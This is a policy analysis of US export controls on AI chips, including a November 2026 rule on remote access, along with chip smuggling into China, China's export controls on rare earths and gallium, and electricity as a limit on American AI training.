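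ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could not buy 10,000 H100s without a licence, but a Singaporean company could buy them and rent them all to ByteDance.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government moved to end that arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later. It is a 132-page interim final rule, a type that agencies can put into force before taking public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

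Its central provision requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will go to such a data centre, so a seller can't avoid the duty by not asking. Officials will review applications case by case.

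A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's score shows how many chips that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is only about 200 chips. At the server power given by Sastry and colleagues, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, which is low by the standards of current data centres. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, 758 chips could repeat that run, one of China's best known of 2024, in about five months. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 15 months and one of 10^26 more than 12 years, so the threshold would not allow a customer to train a model on the scale of today's frontier.

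A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting from several sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up the compute of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The firm advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how compute is added up. A data centre that imports chips for a local customer also needs a separate licence to switch them later to a Chinese one. The rule has no exemption for foreign-made equipment with only a small share of American content, although such exemptions are common elsewhere in export law.

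Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a strong threat to a company that needs to replace its chips every few years. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's position on whether some earlier arrangements were legal is contestable, so operators who thought they had complied may still be at risk.

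Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social-media users see, are exempt. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on these systems. It could also make enforcement harder, because chips used for recommenders can be switched to training language models.

A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. This exemption applies only if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do every month according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore still equip a data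 centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But the exemption doesn't cover the central provision, so Microsoft still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories all have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Even if a customer has a local address, a cloud company in Singapore has to find out who owns the customer, and who owns that owner. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the monthly reports and ownership checks add a panopticon to the chokepoint, because companies around the world now collect information that Washington can use.

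If a processor's designer or the designer's parent company is in one of the countries that now face licensing, the rule also gives the contract chip factory fewer ways to overcome the presumption that the processor needs a licence. This is meant to prevent a Chinese designer from using a company in a third country to place orders with TSMC.

The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so countries no longer face national caps on chips. But the new system can be stricter for the five named countries, because the Diffusion Rule would have let small buyers import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Licence requirements also return for several groups of countries covered by earlier rules, including the Gulf states. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

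The rule's origin was unusual, as the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It appeared at an awkward time, just as President Trump was setting off to meet Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). A year earlier, during a trade truce, Washington had suspended another export rule for 12 months, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports.

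The new rule controls the chip and uses the remote customer as a reason to require a licence. Some news reports describe it, not quite accurately, as treating remote access as an export. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so a Chinese company that rents one there appears to be outside the rule. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Preventing this may take an act of Congress. One bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the government authority over remote access itself.

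### The market's first response

Nvidia began limiting the rental business before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was asking cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers outside China.

The rule had a much larger effect within days. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia looked for American tenants, and rental prices dipped. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. *US chip export control* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Singapore's government said only that it was studying the details.

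SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this business may return if operators obtain licences or find other customers. Even so, the figure is one of the few indications of how much compute Chinese companies were renting, and it suggests that the loophole was large.

SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and keep running finished models on chips abroad. This is plausible because a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, whereas a company can serve users from many small sites, each below the threshold.

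### Chips that reached China anyway

Limits on renting would achieve less if Chinese companies could import the same chips illegally. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been illegally imported into China by the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues now estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needed as much server power as an H100, that would be about 1.2 million chips, towards the top of Epoch's range. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the equivalent in H100s could be higher.

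Public trade data provide part of the evidence. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports, so a Taiwanese server sent to China through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. Nanos and colleagues found that China's reported server imports from Taiwan were 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Such mismatches are normal, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

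They value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy about 27,500 servers, which would draw around 0.4 gigawatts if each held eight B300s. The public figures therefore support only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it.

Criminal cases have involved smaller amounts than Epoch's middle estimate, which would be worth about $20 billion at $30,000 per chip. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and in March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over sales of servers worth about $2.5 billion. Either the authorities have found only a small part of the trade or the estimates are too high.

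The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between the company and Nvidia. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes a headline for a related story that puts chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. The figures could both be right, since some of the chips Megaspeed bought may not have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

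The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang. He had returned to the job by early December. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### How much Huawei can make

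Supporters of controls argue that China can't quickly replace what it loses. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who led the bureau, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's processing power, so even if Huawei met its target, the year's output would equal about 450,000 H100s. That is less than Epoch's middle estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

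Huawei's output is growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On these forecasts, China could replace more of its imported chips every year and still have a shrinking share of the world's compute. McGuire supports strict controls, however, and improvements in Chinese manufacturing could make his forecasts wrong.

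### Fewer large training runs

Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, but he told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

The size of training runs is consistent with this. Epoch AI found in January 2025 that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with about fivefold for leading models elsewhere. Over three years, those rates compound to about 27-fold and 125-fold. But the controls can't explain all of the gap, because the slower growth began before they were introduced in October 2022. Chinese companies also had less money to spend than their American rivals.

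DeepSeek-V3 shows both the effect and its limits. Its developers trained a model with 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text) on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Meta had used more than ten times as many GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier, yet DeepSeek's model performed about as well. The shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to save compute, though many of its savings would have been worth making anyway. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, and the 2023 controls came too late to prevent the training run.

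### A lead measured in months

The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in compute. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford HAI reported that in March 2026 the leading American model was 2.7% ahead on a leaderboard where people vote between two answers. That lead is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

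Epoch's gap is the time Chinese developers take to reach a given level on a set of difficult tests. The leaderboard depends on which answers people prefer, so it can show near-equality even when one model is better at hard problems. Both measures cover only released models, so the true gap is larger if American companies are holding back stronger ones.

Seven months is a small lead if the aim was to make it as large as possible, as Sullivan said. But judging the controls' effect means comparing that lead with the one the United States would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Chinese companies had bought chips before the rules changed, rented others abroad and obtained more through smugglers. They could also learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American models. All of this would shrink the lead even if chips mattered a great deal. The small gap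 is therefore evidence that leaky controls didn't stop Chinese developers from following closely, but it isn't good evidence of what tight controls would do.

A ranking of the best models also doesn't measure how many people each country can serve. A company with few chips may train an excellent model but have too few to run it for millions of users or do the experiments needed for the next one. Controls could therefore affect how widely China uses AI more than the quality of its best model. The 2027 licensing deadline should provide better evidence of their effect, because it removes much of the rented compute while the other sources remain.

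### Lost sales and faster self-reliance

Nvidia's main objection is that controls give its Chinese competitors a protected market. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. That was a real loss, since Nvidia had earned about $17 billion in China in its previous financial year, but the company would not necessarily have earned $17 billion more without the controls. The day after the November rule was announced, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply, as Stan reports. A ban mostly changes who gets the chips when other buyers want all of them. The $4.5 billion write-off was an exception because the H20 was made for China and had few other customers.

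If supply catches up with demand, each lost Chinese sale will cost Nvidia more and leave it less money for research. But selling to China during the current shortage has a drawback for American policy, because each chip sold there is one that an American or allied company doesn't get. The January 2026 limit on H200 volumes was an attempt to reduce this effect.

Nvidia and the Chinese government both argue that the controls speed up China's self-reliance, and there is a good case that they do. Chinese cloud companies preferred Nvidia's chips and its software, which their engineers already knew, and had little reason to help Huawei improve. Once they could no longer count on American supplies, they had to buy Chinese chips and write software for them. Huawei gained customers, revenue and practical experience that subsidies could not easily have provided. Its chips use more electricity for the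 same work, but China can supply it more easily than most countries.

The argument for resuming sales is weaker. China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips since the ZTE case, well before October 2022. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy the chip. Sales can't make China "addicted" to American chips, as Lutnick hoped they would, if its government refuses them. Repeated American reversals probably strengthened Beijing's position, because a Chinese company that planned around the H20 in March 2025 had lost its supply by the end of April.

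The dispute over chip sales can also distract from the controls that matter most to Huawei. The company has plenty of willing customers, so a ban on Nvidia's chips gives it little extra help once Beijing itself discourages imports. Its output is limited by the supply of advanced memory and by the number of working processors SMIC can make without the best machines. A government could allow more chip exports while keeping the restrictions on memory and tools, or do the reverse.

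## China's export controls on minerals

China licenses exports of minerals much as the United States licenses exports of chips. In July 2023, nine months after the first broad American chip controls, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. It later added rare earths and magnets, and in October 2025 it announced rules for goods that foreign companies make outside China. The table includes controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

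| Announced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, for all destinations | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban in principle on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for certain rare earths and magnets, for all destinations | In force |
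| October 2025 | Chinese approval for some foreign-made goods, and limits on sharing technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### From gallium to foreign-made magnets

The ministry first named the United States as a target on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. In the second clause of Announcement No. 46, the ministry stated that exports of gallium and the other listed materials to the United States were "not to be permitted in principle", as translated in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The clause also required closer checks on graphite. "In principle" left room for exceptions, so the clause worked like the American policy of refusing H200 licences by default.

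The April 2025 licences were a response to President Trump's tariffs. They mainly covered heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat.

The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. The economist Simon Evenett describes them in *Divide and Rule?* (2026), a briefing for Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. By his account, a foreign company would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or five cents' worth in a $50 magnet. Magnets made with Chinese technology would also have needed approval, whatever they contained. The United States claims similar authority over foreign factories through its foreign direct product rule.

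The ministry planned to refuse most military buyers and to judge semiconductor cases individually. Evenett cites an assessment that even a processor made in an American factory could have needed Chinese approval. The rules also restricted the transfer of refining and magnet-making technology, which would have made it harder for other countries to replace Chinese supply. The rules were due to take full effect on 1 December 2025.

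### How licences create leverage

Officials can stop a factory by delaying an export licence, even if they never refuse it. When the April 2025 controls began, some manufacturers had about a week's supply of magnets. Suzuki suspended production of one car model in Japan, and Indian carmakers cut output.

Beijing also learns from export licence applications who uses China's minerals. A gallium exporter, for example, has to disclose the end user. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure to Chinese rare earths, argues that Beijing used its licensing system to map its adversaries' defence industries. This is another example of the panopticon effect. The American chip rule of November 2026 collects the same kind of information about Chinese customers.

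Officials can also choose whom to supply. European Union officials reported that China approved about half of licence applications in October 2025 and about 75% by early December. By then the ministry was issuing general licences, which last a year and set a volume for each customer. Evenett notes that these licences favour established buyers. A fixed volume can keep a factory running while leaving it little to stockpile.

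The reasons for a delay are hard to prove. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers four explanations for the shortage of gallium licences. The ministry may have a backlog, it may worry about military uses, it may want to help Chinese makers of gallium-based chips, or it may be saving the metal as a bargaining tool. By early 2026, AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for gallium arsenide customers in the United States. This counts against a simple backlog, but fits military concerns and bargaining about equally well.

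### Shipments and prices

China's exports of raw gallium fell 94% in 2025. Powers-Riggs and colleagues report that the price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the Chinese price held steady. Traders would normally buy in China and sell abroad until the gap closed, so the fact that it has persisted is good evidence that the controls restrict supply. Stockpiling by nervous buyers may explain part of the price increase.

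American imports of raw gallium rose in 2025, but they came mainly from countries that recycle semiconductor scrap, including Germany and Japan. Most of the gallium in that scrap originally came from China. Some Chinese suppliers have also mislabelled the metal and sent it through third countries, much as smugglers send Nvidia chips to China.

Evenett compared China's rare earth exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with those in the same six months of each of the previous four years. Magnet exports rose to every major destination except the United States and the United Kingdom.

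| Destination | Magnets shipped (million kg) | Change from four-year average |
|---|---|---|
| World | 33.2 | +25% |
| European Union | 14.1 | +36% |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4.59 | +22% |
| South Korea | 3.69 | +29% |
| United States | 3.06 | −9% |
| Japan | 1.40 | +50% |
| United Kingdom | 0.31 | −4% |

The American share of these exports fell modestly, from about 12.6% to 9.2%, and weaker American demand could explain some of the drop. Later reports show a larger loss. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) put shipments in the first part of 2026 at 20% below their 2022–2024 average. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported 512 tonnes for August, down 20% from July. But that is almost exactly the monthly average in Evenett's six months, so August looks more like a return to the reduced level than a new cut.

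Shipments of unprocessed rare earths have fallen much more than shipments of magnets. In November 2026, Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS found that American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions (Newsroom America, 2026). The drop was especially steep for yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tons in the eight months after, a fall of 95%. Aerospace manufacturers reported rationing yttrium.

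Evenett also found no direct shipments of dysprosium metal to the United States after the truce, but this is weaker evidence of the controls' effect. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* points out that American companies had imported only traces of dysprosium directly before the controls. They buy it inside magnets and other finished products.

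The evidence on Japan is mixed. Baskaran and Martin rank it with the United States among the countries hit hardest, yet its magnet imports from China reached a record. Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (May 2026) also named Japan among the worst affected and reported that China's total exports of heavy rare earths were still down by half. Evenett's figures leave out oxides and other compounds, so Japanese companies could be receiving plenty of magnets but be short of the materials to make their own.

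The documented production stoppages were in car plants, and there is little evidence that the controls have directly harmed AI. Many data centres use gallium nitride chips to convert power, so a long gallium shortage could affect them. So far, the mineral controls have affected AI mainly through the concessions the American government made to relieve shortages in other industries.

### What Washington conceded

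Washington made its first concessions within months of China's April 2025 controls. In a deal to restore rare-earth supplies, it agreed to let Chinese students into American universities. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* calls this a sharp pivot from an announcement by Rubio a week earlier. When the administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales that July, Lutnick said the decision was part of the trade deal over magnets.

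The larger bargain followed the October rules. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States lowered tariffs and postponed its Affiliates Rule for the same period. That rule, then a month old, extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. It would have covered thousands of Chinese businesses. The Wire China (2025) concluded that the rare-earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay it.

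Minerals were probably the main reason, but the Busan deal also covered port fees, farm purchases and the ownership of TikTok. Without the deal, tariffs above 100% would also have returned.

The two governments gave different accounts of what China had agreed to. The White House said general licences would mean "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China published no comparable promise. About a week later it suspended the second clause of Announcement No. 46, but it kept the ban on exports to military users and, as the Washington think tank FDD (2025) noted, the April 2025 licensing system. According to the consultancy BRG's *Don't Celebrate—Yet* (2025), the American pause was becoming a formal regulatory stay, while China's depended on administrative discretion. Companies therefore had to apply for Chinese licences to find out how much China's commitment would help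 them.

By May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, the White House had lowered its claims, saying in its summary only that China would address concerns about shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* took the change as implicit acceptance of China's licensing system. The list of minerals was also odd, because the April 2025 controls had never included neodymium, as Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global (2026).

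### A truce extended two months at a time

Both governments kept the truce but added restrictions. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. In July US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told the Senate that the United States was not getting enough critical minerals from China.

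On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of 10 November 2026, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Greer later said that the two countries had agreed on two six-month extensions but settled for two months because of doubts about compliance, EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reports. China was more positive, saying that the extension created space for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

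On 6 November Bessent and Greer told Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing must immediately carry out its commitments on rare earths and farm purchases (AsiaOne, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*, 2026). Three days later China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The American rule on remote access to chips followed on 16 November.

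Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Greer said the next day that the leaders had not agreed to extend the truce again, and that much depended on getting rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". He also said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests for licences. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

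On 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January, 17 days after the truce is due to end. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who saw the extension as a sign of goodwill.

### Does each side now deter the other?

The Busan agreement suggests a kind of mutual deterrence, in which both countries hold back on export controls because the United States fears losing Chinese minerals and China fears losing American technology. Zhang (2025) describes China's pause as a tactical move by a country aware of both its dominance and its vulnerabilities. CSIS writes that the need to negotiate over rare earths has repeatedly limited how the United States uses tariffs, sanctions and export controls.

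For this to work, each side must be able to do serious harm by withholding something the other can't soon replace, and carrying out the threat must hurt it relatively little. Each must also believe that the other will reward restraint, because a government that expects to lose its supplies whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

The United States and China can both do serious harm with export controls, but China's mineral controls act faster. A car factory may run out of magnets in a week, whereas a Chinese data centre cut off from new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones for years. China's threat is therefore more useful in a sudden crisis, while chip controls do more harm over time, as each new generation of chips widens the gap with the ones China already has.

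China would also lose fairly little revenue by carrying out its threats. Powers-Riggs and colleagues put the world's yearly consumption of gallium, for example, at less than a thousand tonnes, which would be worth under $1.85 billion even at the record price of $1,850 per kilogram. The United States loses more when it blocks chip sales, but Nvidia can sell most of those chips elsewhere because demand exceeds supply.

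Rewards for restraint are harder to find. American officials have tightened chip controls repeatedly since 2022, and China has less reason to show restraint when it is already being penalized. They issued the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while still asking China for more rare earths. Greer said the rule closed loopholes in existing policy and that retaliation would be disproportionate, though some would not be unusual. China kept shipments of several minerals low even after promising to ease supply.

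China extended the suspension of its gallium export ban eight days after the chip rule. This could be evidence that China was deterred, but it may only have wanted to keep talks going. Export licensing already keeps most of its gallium in the country, so restoring the ban would have added little pressure.

Deterrence seems to work better against large, sudden measures than against gradual ones. China has kept its October 2025 rules suspended, and the truce under which Washington paused the Affiliates Rule still stands. Both governments may be holding back because they fear the other's response. That fear has not stopped either from adding companies to lists, closing loopholes or approving licences slowly.

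### Refineries outside China

Even if the two sides deter each other now, the balance may not last. In November 2025, Herndon's *The Rare Earth Pause* predicted that the American position would improve so much within a year that China's mineral threat would not "hit anywhere near as hard". A year later, American officials were still pressing for deliveries, so the forecast was too optimistic about timing, though it may still prove right that the threat will weaken.

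CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in American government commitments to rare-earth projects. Because Chinese producers could undercut a newcomer's prices, the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The department also promised to buy all the magnets from the company's second American factory. MP Materials then raised $1 billion from private lenders.

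Production has grown more slowly than funding. Mountain Pass produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, about a third of American consumption. Imports supplied the other 18,100 tons, and 71% of those came from China. On these figures, China still supplied nearly half of what American companies used.

Heavy rare earths are harder to replace. In May 2025, the Australian company Lynas became the first to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide outside China, at its refinery in Malaysia. By 2026 it had an American commitment to buy its rare-earth oxides at a minimum price, and MP Materials had a government loan to add heavy rare-earth separation at Mountain Pass. Australia is also financing a refinery for Iluka, and the Pentagon plans to fund a 49% stake in one in Saudi Arabia. But several new separation methods have worked only in pilot plants. CSIS expects the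 American projects to meet much of the country's defence demand by the end of the decade but is less sure about commercial demand.

New gallium plants will probably not reach full capacity before mid-2027. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* forecasts that most new mineral projects will not reach full scale until about 2035. So China's leverage should weaken unevenly. An American arms maker with guaranteed supplies could become fairly secure while a carmaker still depends on Chinese export licences.

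Stockpiles could help sooner, since many users need only small amounts. The United States has launched Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of strategic minerals. Powers-Riggs and colleagues warn that large government purchases during a shortage could push prices up and make the shortage worse. A reserve is much easier to build when Chinese supplies are plentiful, so Beijing has a reason to limit licences even during a truce.

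Companies can also redesign products to use less of a controlled mineral, but this takes time and the new versions may perform worse. A maker of drone motors told reporters that the October rules could force it to redesign its products and find other suppliers.

CSIS argues that China's controls have backfired by driving other countries to build supply chains without it. In response to the controls, European carmakers doubled or tripled their orders from one German magnet producer, and the United States has signed more than 40 critical-mineral agreements since Trump returned to office. But most of those agreements aren't legally binding, and a company with a reliable Chinese licence has less reason to pay for a more expensive alternative. China also sent more magnets to Europe and Southeast Asia and fewer to the United States, which may have kept some customers from leaving.

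## Electricity as a limit on training in the United States

American AI companies talk about electricity much as governments talk about chips and rare earths. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called electricity "a strategic asset". OpenAI's public version, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, contains the line "Electrons are the new oil".

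Bigger training runs have so far produced better models, but they need more chips and therefore more power. In 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* quotes the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on companies to build AI infrastructure "and the energy to power it". In the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said that countries with secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity would be "one step ahead".

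American companies and officials fear that power plants and power lines will be built too slowly, creating a bottleneck at home. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* observes that "innovation policy" is starting to look like "infrastructure policy".

### The largest sites

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to track 99 large AI data centres, most of them American. The table gives its estimates for the five largest in late November 2026. IT power is the capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

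| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Power is only a rough guide to what a site can train. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own chips. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20% to IT power at peak for companies like Google and Amazon and 40% for most others, but average use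 is 60–80% of capacity.

The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI finds that the record for compute has doubled every seven. As yearly growth rates, these are

2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 for power

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 for compute

Dividing the yearly growth factor for compute by the one for power gives about 1.4, so each watt supports roughly 40% more compute every year. That matches Epoch's separate estimate of how fast AI hardware is becoming more efficient.

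Construction plans point to slower growth in power. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in mid-2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be above 4,000 megawatts by then. Owners may still enlarge their plans, and companies can spread training across several sites. Epoch has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

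### One gigawatt for 100 days

A gigawatt site rarely spends all its power on one model. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written in 2025, divides AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and answering users. But suppose that a company did give a full gigawatt to a single training run for 100 days:

1 gigawatt × 24 hours × 100 days = 2,400 gigawatt-hours = 2.4 terawatt-hours

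American power stations generated about 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the run's share would be

2.4 ÷ 4,430 ≈ 0.05%

IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that American electricity consumption will rise by close to 2% this year, or nearly 90 terawatt-hours, enough for more than 35 such training runs. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), all AI together uses only a few percent of the country's electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning.

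The United States as a whole has enough energy for training, but developers lack firm power, meaning power they can count on at any hour, at a particular place and by a particular date. Yearly totals don't show where and when power is available. El Paso Electric, a utility with 465,000 customers, has a peak load of 2.4 gigawatts, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A one-gigawatt data centre would add more than 40% to that load, and would need power on still winter nights as well as sunny afternoons. It couldn't use spare electricity from another state without a line to carry it.

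### Getting a connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a grid connection of a certain size. The utility's engineers then model whether the network can carry the new load on the hottest day of the year, or after a major line fails. If it can't, someone has to pay for upgrades. A large data centre usually needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and it may need new transmission lines.

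Waits for power vary widely by place. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new connections there could take up to seven years. Lehane says that equipment alone often takes more than two years to arrive, and cites a transmission line between Iowa and Wisconsin that took 13 years to complete. If a region needs new power plants, those also involve a five-year wait.

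Building a data centre takes less time than getting power from a utility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. A developer that starts building when it applies for power can therefore finish years before the utility is ready to supply it.

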